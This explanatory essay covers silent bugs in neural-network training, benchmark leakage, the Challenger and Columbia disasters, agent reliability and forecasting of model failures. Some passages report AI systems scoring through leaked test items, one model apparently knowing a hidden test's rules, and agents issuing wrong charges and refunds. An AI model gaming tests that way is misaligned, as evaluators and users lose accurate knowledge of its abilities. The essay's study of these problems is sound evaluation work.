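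Faults in a neural network are seldom as visible to its developers as a heaving bridge deck. A training program with a bug may still run to the end and produce a network that works, but less well than it should, and a disappointing score may be the only symptom.

The AI researcher Karpathy (2019) warned in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* that training "fails silently". In one of his examples, a programmer adds mirror images of the training pictures to get more data but forgets to change the labels, so a mirrored left arrow is still labelled "left". The network may learn to recognise mirrored pictures and reverse its answers for them. It then performs surprisingly well, so nobody looks for the bug.

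Karpathy thought that a misconfigured network would usually still train but perform slightly worse. That was a practitioner's impression, but later counts show that silent faults are at least common. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 61 faults, 32 of them silent, in the software that Amazon's teams use to train large language models. A study they cite found that 24.3% of 1,000 repaired bugs in four deep-learning frameworks had produced wrong results without a crash. Both counts leave out the bugs that nobody has found, and most of those are probably silent.

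A network's loss, which measures its error during training, can look normal even when something has gone wrong. During the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, copies of some weights on different processors drifted apart when they should have stayed identical. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a bug in gradient clipping, the step that limits how far one batch of examples can change the weights, and reports that the loss looked healthy throughout. BLOOM's developers took ten days to notice the problem and four more to diagnose and fix it, in a run that occupied 384 processors for three and a half months.

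A low score can also result from a hard task or too little data, without any mistake by the developer. It is surprising only if the developer had reason to expect a better one, so Karpathy recommends getting reference scores first. The developer can train a very simple model, measure how well people do the task, and train the network on blank inputs. If training on real pictures gives no better results than training on blank ones, the network is not using the pictures.

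### Two checks on a new network

Developers can make sharper predictions about the loss. For a classifier, the loss on one example is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. An untrained network has no reason to prefer any of K classes, so it should give each a probability of about 1/K, and the average loss should start near

−ln(1/K) = ln K

A classifier that starts by giving ten classes equal probability should have an initial cross-entropy loss of about 2.303. If the program reports 0.072 for a batch of 32 examples, it may have divided the loss by 32 twice. If it reports 8, the network is starting out with confident but wrong predictions.

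The check needs some judgement, because a few sound networks fail it. Gwardys (2026) found in *torchtest2* that standard versions of two image classifiers, EfficientNet and MNASNet, start with a loss of two to six times ln K when they have ten classes, because of how their programmers set the initial weights.

Among other faults, Wen and colleagues found one that scrambled part of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the program loaded it, by swapping the rows and columns of some square tables of weights. Because the model had already been trained, its loss in further training should have started low, at 1.48, but it started at 17.08. A model would get that loss by guessing evenly among 26 million options, far more than the number of word fragments any language model chooses from. The loss then fell as usual, and the run passed the tests for stable training because those tests did not check the loss's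 actual value.

The other standard check is to train the network on a handful of examples until it gets them exactly right. A network with millions of weights can easily memorise five pictures, so if the loss does not fall almost to zero, something is broken. Perhaps the program never updates some of the weights. But the check cannot detect wrong labels, since the network memorises those just as easily.

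Gwardys measured how much such checks catch by planting 17 kinds of silent bug in 103 healthy networks. Training on a single batch exposed 24% of the bugs, while a suite of 18 checks exposed 78%. The first figure may understate what Karpathy's version of the single-batch test would catch, because Gwardys passed any network whose loss fell by 10%, whereas Karpathy asks for the lowest loss achievable. The second figure probably overstates how well the suite would do on real bugs, which are harder to design checks for than planted ones. Of 28 real cases that programmers had posted on Stack Overflow, only three were silent bugs that checks of this kind could reach.

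The suite found one previously unknown bug in GCViT, a widely used image classifier. A network's answer for one picture should not depend on the other pictures processed with it, but GCViT's did. No one could have seen this from the accuracy or the loss.

### When a network scores better than expected

A developer who expects 70% accuracy on a test and gets 95% has also been surprised, but may be too pleased to investigate. One possible cause is leakage, in which the network gets information about the right answers that it would not have in real use. In the simplest case, the test questions were in the training data.

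*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's language model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 100% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises. The researchers gave it one exercise and let it keep writing after it had answered. It wrote out the next exercises in order, with the official solutions, and reproduced a misspelling of "example" as "examble". The researchers recovered 96.3% of the set this way. When they marked every leaked exercise wrong, the score fell to 3.66%. That score is a lower bound, because the model might have solved many of the leaked exercises unaided.

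The misspelling is much better evidence of leakage than the perfect score. A capable model could solve all 164 exercises without having seen them, but it would be very unlikely to make the same typing error in the same place. All four models in the study also reproduced between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but this is weak evidence. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can guess the other.

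Newer models' answers sometimes seem to reflect rules that the models were never given. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When researchers prompted it to list its instructions, its list included the exact vocal ranges that a hidden test would check, though the task did not mention them. An automatic judge found apparent knowledge of hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for the model's predecessor. Some of these may be good guesses, since harmony textbooks give vocal ranges, but guessing alone would not easily explain so large an increase.

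A surprisingly high score is a reason to look for leakage, but leakage can also be present when a score looks ordinary. ERNIE got 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That score would not make anyone suspicious today, yet 80% of the problems had leaked. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) found heavy contamination in public collections of brain scans, and removing it did not change the classifiers' scores. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination works reliably in every setting.

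### Why people explain warnings away

The sociologist Barry Turner argued in 1978 that disasters result from what he called failures of foresight. As Vaughan (2024) summarizes his argument in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, people could have acted on early signs but overlooked them because of their beliefs about the world and their rules about what counted as a hazard. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) similarly observes that warnings typically precede major bridge collapses, but designers seldom give them explicit attention.

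Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger shows how this can happen among careful people. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke up soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and NASA had known for years that O-rings were being damaged in flight. The press concluded that managers had knowingly taken a risk to keep to the schedule, but Vaughan disagreed after studying the records.

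The engineers had expected no damage to the rings. When they first found some, in 1981, they analysed it, judged it acceptable and made a repair. They found no damage after the next flight, so they thought they had solved the problem. When damage returned, tests indicated that the second ring would hold if the first one failed. The engineers accepted a little more damage each time, until a departure from the design had become normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

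Bayes' rule helps explain why each decision could seem reasonable. Suppose that damage on a given flight is three times as likely with an unsafe joint as with a safe one, and that the engineers start with a 1% chance that the joint is unsafe. Damage on one flight raises this to about 3%, which they might accept. Damage on five flights, if each is independent evidence, multiplies the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raises the chance to about 71%. But engineers who start again from 1% for each flight will get about 3% every time.

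The clean flight after the 1981 repair was also only weak evidence that the repair had worked. If damage occurs on one flight in three, a repair that does nothing will still be followed by a clean flight two times in three.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting because of the cold. They proposed a minimum of 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature at the coldest previous launch, where the ring damage had been worst. They had prepared their charts in a hurry, and some of the data contradicted the limit. NASA's managers attacked the analysis. Four Thiokol managers then conferred without the engineers and reversed the recommendation. When NASA asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. The 34 participants were in three places and could not see one another, so NASA did not know that Thiokol's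 engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people elsewhere were preparing to cancel the launch.

Vaughan argues that the participants followed their usual rules, though she doesn't deny that the schedule mattered, since a midnight deadline for fuelling caused the hurry over the charts. One of those rules was that a recommendation needed consistent numbers behind it, which placed the burden of proof on the people who wanted to stop. They could not meet it, because nobody could prove either that the joint would fail in such cold or that it would seal.

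NASA repeated the pattern with the foam insulation on the shuttle's fuel tank. Pieces often broke off and chipped the heat-resistant tiles. Shields describes in *The Epistemic Value of Cautionary Tales* how managers came to assume that the shuttle could withstand the impacts. In 2003 a large piece punched a hole in the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up as it returned to Earth. The earlier impacts had shown only that the tiles could survive small pieces of foam. The official investigation found that managers had missed the danger partly because nobody had analysed the trends.

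### The case for hindsight

Stories like these make warnings look clearer than they were, because investigators work back from an accident to the anomaly that preceded it and don't investigate the anomalies that came to nothing. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and its engineers expected anomalies on every part of it. It would never have flown if they had grounded it for every departure from its design. Vaughan writes that what later seemed to be clear signals of danger looked different at the time.

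Gwardys's experiment shows how serious this problem can be, because it includes the healthy systems that accident reports leave out. The suite gave a warning or an outright failure on 30% of the healthy networks, mostly because of features that their designers had intended, and on about 90% of the networks with planted bugs. If one new network in ten has such a bug, a network that triggers either kind of alert has only a 25% chance of having one. Outright failures are more informative. They occurred on 4% of the healthy networks and 81% of those with bugs, so a network that triggers one has about a 70% chance of having a bug.

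Some accidents give no usable warning. Shields describes one at an Idaho laboratory in 1998, where workers cut the power to a room before doing maintenance. They had already disabled the carbon dioxide fire-suppression system with a software command, but a stray electrical pulse set it off without the usual 30-second alarm, and one man died. The control panel only sometimes produced such a pulse when it switched to battery power, and investigators had great difficulty reproducing it. Shields asks what anyone would have needed to know the day before. No anomaly would have alerted them to the pulse, but they could still have asked what would happen if the gas came on, and they could have put breathing equipment within reach.

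The hindsight objection is less convincing for the two shuttles, because engineers picked out the right anomaly before anyone knew the outcome. Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch, so its warning did not follow a series of false alarms. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked several times for satellite photographs of the damage. Managers refused, partly because taking the photographs would delay the next launch and partly because they thought nothing could be done.

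### Which anomalies justify stopping

Engineers can't stop for every anomaly, but three things distinguished the O-ring damage from ordinary shuttle anomalies, and all three were knowable in 1985. First, the design model had ruled the damage out, so its occurrence was evidence against the model. Second, the damage kept recurring and getting worse after engineers thought they had explained it. Third, an O-ring failure would destroy the shuttle and put seven lives at risk, whereas an equally surprising fault in a cabin light would not.

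The evidence needed to justify a delay depends on how bad the failure would be. If a delay costs $1 million and would prevent the loss of a vehicle worth $3 billion, it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss exceeds one in 3,000, even without counting the lives of the crew. The engineers therefore did not have to show that the joint would probably fail. If the same delay could prevent only a $10 million repair, the chance of needing that repair would have to exceed one in ten.

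Engineers can also stop without abandoning the project. Often they need only make one more observation, which can take very little time or money compared with what is at risk. A developer can check the starting loss before committing hundreds of processors to a run, and photographs of Columbia's wing would have cost far less than the shuttle.

Before dismissing an anomaly, an engineer should have an explanation that predicts something else, and should check that prediction. For example, EfficientNet's starting loss may be high because its code draws the last layer's initial weights from a wider range when there are fewer classes. If so, the loss should start much closer to ln K with 1,000 classes than with ten, which a developer can test in a few minutes. If the loss is still several times too high with 1,000 classes, the explanation is wrong and there may be a bug.

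## How well a network's failures can be predicted

A network that has passed every check for bugs and leaked test questions will still fail at some tasks. Anyone who wants to use it for a particular job needs to know which ones, and an average score doesn't show this. For example, two AI agents, which are language models with tools for actions such as changing a flight booking, might both succeed 90% of the time. A steady agent always fails on the same tenth of its tasks and always completes the rest, while an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task.

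Outcome consistency measures the difference between them. A tester runs each task several times, works out p, the share of runs that succeed, and averages

(2p − 1)²

over all the tasks. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent has a p of 1 on nine tasks in ten and 0 on the tenth, so its outcome consistency is 1.0. The erratic agent has a p of 0.9 on every task, which gives 0.8², or 0.64. If a company gives the erratic agent the same job on five days running, the chance that all five attempts succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The steady agent would get all five right on nine jobs out of ten.

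The erratic agent is the better choice for someone who can recognise a failure and try again. It will get nearly any job done, because the chance that five attempts all fail is one in 100,000, whereas retrying never helps with the steady agent. The steady agent's advantage is that a user who knows which tasks it fails at can avoid them, as with the self-driving car that cannot cope with fog. The erratic agent's failures cannot be avoided this way, because the best possible forecast is a 90% chance of success on every task. Even the steady agent's failures may not be predictable, because the user may see no pattern in the tasks it fails at.

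### Two years of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures the reliability of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers, at Princeton University, divided reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way each time, and robustness is whether it copes with faults and rewording. They define predictability as whether the agent's stated confidence matches how well it performs. Safety is how rarely it breaks rules and how little harm results when it does.

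The group tested agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that have to browse the web and handle files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times. The group also reworded every instruction in five ways, changed the format of the data the agents received, and injected faults, such as failed tool calls, with a probability of 20%.

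Over the two years, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The newest agents broke far fewer rules, although incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their stated confidence was also closer to their success rates. But outcome consistency was low in all 15 models, so agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. Most agents recovered well from the injected faults, yet many did worse when the group rephrased a request.

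If anything, the consistency scores are too high. With only five runs, the share of successes often differs from the true rate by chance, which raises the average score. The erratic agent, whose true value is 0.64, would score about 0.71 on average, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 instead of 0. The group also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where it could, which it says may make them look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

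The study has other limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the group ran each with only one set of supporting software, so another set might give different results. A language model judged whether agents had broken rules, and it can make mistakes. The choice of measures was partly subjective.

Faults in a test can also make an agent look unpredictable. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the key. An agent that completed such a task correctly and reported high confidence would have appeared overconfident. When the Princeton group removed the faulty tasks, the agents' confidence matched their results much better, but their consistency did not reliably improve.

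### Confidence that tells a user something

An agent's stated confidence can be accurate on average and still be useless for deciding which results to check. Testers measure calibration, the match between confidence and success, by grouping tasks by reported confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its success rate. If an agent reports 80% confidence on 50 tasks and completes 40 of them, it is well calibrated on that group. But an agent that succeeds at 90% of all tasks and reports 90% every time is also perfectly calibrated, and its reports don't help the user find the 10% that failed.

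Discrimination is how well the confidence figures separate successes from failures. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. For example, an agent might report 95%, 90% and 70% confidence on three tasks it completed, and 80% and 60% on two it failed. The success has the higher figure in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

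In the Princeton study, calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Calibration can improve without discrimination. If an agent is always 15 points too confident, subtracting 15 from every figure corrects its calibration, but the tasks ranked by confidence stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. Better discrimination requires information about the individual task.

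The study's overall score for predictability hides this distinction. It is

1 − the average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91. One that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% scores 0.75. Neither gives any hint of which tasks it failed, so a rise in this score may reflect nothing but higher accuracy. The separate figures for calibration and discrimination, which the group also reports, are more informative.

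The group asked for each agent's confidence after it had finished the task. That can help a user decide whether to check the result, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to hand over the task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python exercises before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which exercises they could solve. The models had to give these estimates without extended reasoning, because otherwise they could have solved the exercise in the process.

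*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that asking a model to rate its skill from a general description of a task was a comparatively unreliable guide to how well it would do. The probabilities that models gave for individual cases were often consistently too high or consistently too low. This kind of error is fairly easy to correct once someone has measured it, but measuring it requires cases with known answers.

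### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models' errors follow a consistent direction or vary from one attempt to the next. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. In a simple version, a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and the target is 1. The erratic agent's average on any task is 0.9, so its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. On a task that the steady agent always fails, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0. Error incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, which is 90% for the erratic agent and zero for the steady one.

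In the summer of 2025 the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In every model and every kind of task, errors became less consistent as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions.

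Hägele and colleagues tested whether question difficulty could explain this result, since harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning. They compared attempts at the same question, dividing them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but errors were much less consistent in the longer attempts. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore cannot explain the inconsistency, but the comparison does not prove that long reasoning causes it. Perhaps a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one can support any of them. Errors in longer attempts would then be less consistent because of the questions, whichever model answered them.

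The results on model size are mixed, and Hägele and colleagues call the overall relationship between model intelligence and how much errors vary "inconsistent". Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were no more consistent and sometimes less so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

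The measure itself is open to objection. It is a ratio, so it does not show how many errors a model makes. For a single task with success rate p, scored as above, the variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is 1 − p, which gives

error incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

An agent that improves from 50% to 90% on a task therefore becomes more incoherent by this measure, even though it fails a fifth as often and its outcome consistency rises from 0 to 0.64. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an error incoherence of zero. The formula for the multiple-choice questions is different, but it is also a ratio. This objection barely affects the comparison of long and short attempts, because accuracy was about the same in both. It matters more for the results on model size, since larger models are also more accurate.

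The conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure simply "incoherence", which suggests confused thinking in general. The revised version uses the narrower term but still argues that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. The experiments are weak evidence for that, because nearly all of them used tasks with a known right answer and none looked for hidden goals. The paper also warns that a badly chosen training goal would produce consistent errors.

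The result on length is the useful one for predicting failures, because on long tasks a user can infer relatively little from one failed attempt about how the next will go. Scattered errors are also easier to reduce by repetition. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to a science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. If the erratic agent attempts a yes-or-no question five times, the majority answer is right 99.1% of the time, provided that its failures are independent, but the steady agent gains nothing from voting. Voting also requires that the attempts have no consequences until the vote, so it cannot help an agent that has already paid out a refund.

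### What people expect of a model

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone, because a person who checks its output can compensate for the failures. This holds only if the person notices the errors.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether people can tell where to expect errors and whether they notice them. They studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest being 2023 versions of GPT-4. The models did additions, solved anagrams, answered questions on geography and science, and rearranged information, for example by reformatting a timetable. The researchers put each question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers.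 They also asked people how hard such questions were, and used the replies to rate the difficulty of every question from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it.

On average, the models failed more often at questions that people considered hard. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which a user could safely assume that a model's answers were right. None of the LLaMA models got 60% of the easiest questions right in any of the five subjects. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and hard questions, and it was nearly perfect on a range of easy questions only in science. A user who had watched a model correctly add two 50-digit numbers would reasonably trust it with 3,913 + 92, but the researchers give this as an example of a sum that such a model might get wrong.

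The later models also declined to answer much less often than the early ones, and wrong answers replaced many of the non-answers. In a second study, people who judged whether the models' answers were correct often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as hard. The participants' error rate was low enough to be safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, so a chemist checking chemistry answers might do better.

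The study left out models that use external tools or extended reasoning, and its error rates do not apply to current systems. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length. That model rearranged "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". These examples show that extended reasoning did not remove the problem, but the researchers picked them to illustrate it, so they cannot be used to estimate how common it was.

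The surprise at "mummy" comes from inferring one success from another, which people do all the time. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this inference, which they call the human generalization function. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left the estimate unchanged. The researchers therefore used a program to find pairs more likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 judgements covering 79 kinds of task.

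Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a more capable model can produce worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, but they give the second all three types of question because it seems good at mathematics. With 100 questions of each type, the first model answers 100 questions, all correctly, while the second answers 300 and gets 200 right.

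The second model has produced more correct answers, so it is worse only if mistakes do enough harm. If a right answer does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does c units of harm, the net benefit to users is 100 for the first model and 200 − 100c for the second. The second is worse if c is greater than 1, that is, if a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good.

The survey gave similar results. The researchers trained a program on the participants' judgements and used it to simulate which questions people would give to various models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes did little harm. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose for them, because a short exchange had left people overconfident. These choices were simulated, and real users might learn from their mistakes over weeks of use.

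*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that people quickly notice when their expectations of a model are wrong. In the study, 162 people used language models to create images, write outreach messages and devise acronyms. The researchers varied both the standard of the model and how they presented it, and found that users' evaluations reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. Generalising from one task to another is also risky. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that performance varied greatly between tasks built from the same dataset, so a model that predicts people's incomes well from a survey might do badly at predicting their health. The paper recommends testing a model on the exact task it will be used for.

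### Programs that forecast failures

Testing a model on every new task in advance is often impractical, so researchers have tried to build programs that forecast how it will do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated questions by what they demand of the answerer. They wrote 18 scoring guides, most of which cover an ability, such as logical reasoning, or a field of knowledge, such as natural science. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters. The researchers also gave each question a nineteenth score for how hard its answer would be to guess.

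The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and measured each model's abilities on the same scales. A model's logical reasoning ability, for example, is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the version of the study published in Nature, use these profiles to explain some puzzling results. A small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem demands 2 or less on each of these scales, while a hard OlymMATH problem demands about 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions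 that require less reasoning than the olympiad problems but much more scientific knowledge.

The researchers trained a separate predictor for each model to forecast its success on individual questions. Each predictor was a random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees, and it turned the 19 numbers for a question into a probability of success. They tested the predictors on questions similar to the training data, on kinds of task that were not in the training data, and on whole benchmarks that were not in it. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models. The last column roughly converts AUROC into practical terms, assuming that a predictor's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width.

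| Questions | AUROC | Average calibration error | Right answers a user would reject in order to catch 90% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.84 | 1 percentage point | 45% |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 2 points | 52% |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points | 63% |

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and its user wants to catch 90 of the 100 wrong answers. With an AUROC of 0.84, the user has to set aside 495 questions, 405 of which the model would have answered correctly. The model gets 10 of the remaining 505 wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2%. With an AUROC of 0.75, the user has to set aside 655 questions, and the model gets about 3% of the rest wrong. Whether this is worth doing depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether someone else can handle the questions set aside.

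These forecasts are far better than the average score usually quoted for a model. An average assigns the same probability to every question, so its AUROC is 0.5. The researchers also trained a version of Llama to forecast success from the text of the question. It matched the random forest's 0.84 on familiar material, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. It took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. The forest works from demands that people can read, so a user can also see why it predicts a failure.

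Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on unfamiliar tasks. Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time. The 88% may be an AUROC rather than an accuracy, since the paper reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar material, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new tasks.

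The predictor is itself a program trained on data, and its accuracy drops on new benchmarks because they differ from that data, a common problem called distribution shift. It is therefore least reliable on unfamiliar questions, where users most need a forecast. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the training questions, which barely covered some combinations of demands and included too few problems that the best models fail. They expect better coverage to restore the accuracy seen on familiar questions, but they have not shown this. AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others, which is discouraging because most of the strongest models now reason at length.

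Some of the uncertainty comes from the models themselves, and better coverage could not remove it. If a model answers a question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, a forecaster cannot tell from any description of the question whether the next attempt will be correct. This limit probably matters more for agents, because the Princeton group found that their consistency was low. The 20 benchmarks included few tasks that require a series of actions, so an AUROC of 0.84 on exam-style questions is weak evidence of how well the same method would forecast an agent's failures.

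## Whether a good record can replace understanding

A program that forecasts a network's failures has learned from the network's past results. Some sceptics think that past results, however good, cannot justify relying on a network for anything critical. In a strong version of this argument, Worden (2026) claims in *AI and World Models* that nobody can safely rely on a device without a theory that predicts what it will do in untried conditions. Worden argues that no such theory exists for trained networks, so they should not perform critical tasks, such as flying an aircraft, unless a better understood system can overrule them.

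One can reply that a long record of success is enough, that people can predict failures without explaining them, or that researchers can find out how networks work.

### A multiplication table of unknown origin

Worden argues that in ordinary engineering, people test a device mainly to gain confidence in a theory of it, which then covers the cases they have not tested. Testing ten cases out of thousands would be nearly pointless if it showed only that those ten work. A good theory also rules out some situations. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it runs on rails and hardly ever leaves them, so its makers need not work out how it would behave on a beach.

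A simpler theory needs fewer tests. Worden thinks that the only complete theory of a neural network is the list of its billions of weights, and that the only way to predict an output from that list is to run the network. Further training does not help, because it changes the list without making it simpler.

Worden compares this to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table. Nobody knows where the table came from. The program passes 120 tests, which in Worden's view shows only that those 120 entries are right. A pocket calculator that passed the same tests would deserve far more trust, because its designers can prove that its method works for any pair of numbers. The tests only have to confirm that they built it correctly.

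Worden is right about the calculator but understates what the 120 successes show about the table. Suppose the tester chose the pairs at random from the sums that users will ask for. If a tenth of the answers were wrong, the chance of passing all 120 tests would be 0.9¹²⁰, or about three in a million. The tester can therefore be confident, without understanding the table, that fewer than a tenth of the answers users get will be wrong. The tests cannot show that the table has no errors, or that any particular untested entry is right.

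### What a clean record shows

If a device fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials pass without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than about 3/n, with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. For Worden's table, the limit is 3/120, or 2.5%.

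In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. After 100 operations without a death, the risk could still be 3%. They advised using the rule only for more than 30 patients, since the approximation is poor for small numbers. With ten patients it gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

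The rule needs no theory of how the device works, but it holds only if future cases resemble past ones. A surgeon who starts operating on older and sicker patients can no longer claim a risk below 3%. Distribution shift likewise makes a network's record a weaker guide to its future performance.

### Robotaxis

Worden accepts that a self-driving taxi containing a neural network is safe if its expected safety is better than a human driver's and nobody can sabotage it. But the evidence that a taxi is safer than a human driver comes mainly from counting crashes, which requires no theory of its network. Worden would answer that the safety case must cover the whole vehicle, including any controls around the network. That is reasonable, but the crash record also reflects how the whole vehicle performs, including those controls.

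Quartz (2026) reports that over more than 220 million miles in five cities, Waymo's driverless taxis had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on comparable routes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The overall crash rate was 68% lower, although in Austin, where the study covered few miles, it was 4% higher.

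The record is less informative about deaths because they are rare. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it does better. *Certified Control* (2021) puts the figure at 275 million, and Waymo's 220 million miles would fall short of either even if they included no deaths. Results for a single city are even less informative. Waymo (2026) calculates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over the distance its taxis had covered in Atlanta. Even a record of no such crashes would be weak evidence that the taxis are safer, since human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result.

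A record of failures is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the system was used. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, looked at disengagements, moments when a test car leaves self-driving mode, in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 and Zoox 58, but Waymo's cars had driven so much further that their rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's. Pan and colleagues warn that collections of incidents involving AI agents usually don't include the number of tasks or hours behind them. Without that number, 50 incidents could mean that a system is dangerous or just that it is widely used.

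The type of failure also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can allow a car's planned move or stop it. If the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, a log that records only "four failures" does not show how many were needless braking and how many were missed dangers. The paper shows that conclusions drawn from such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

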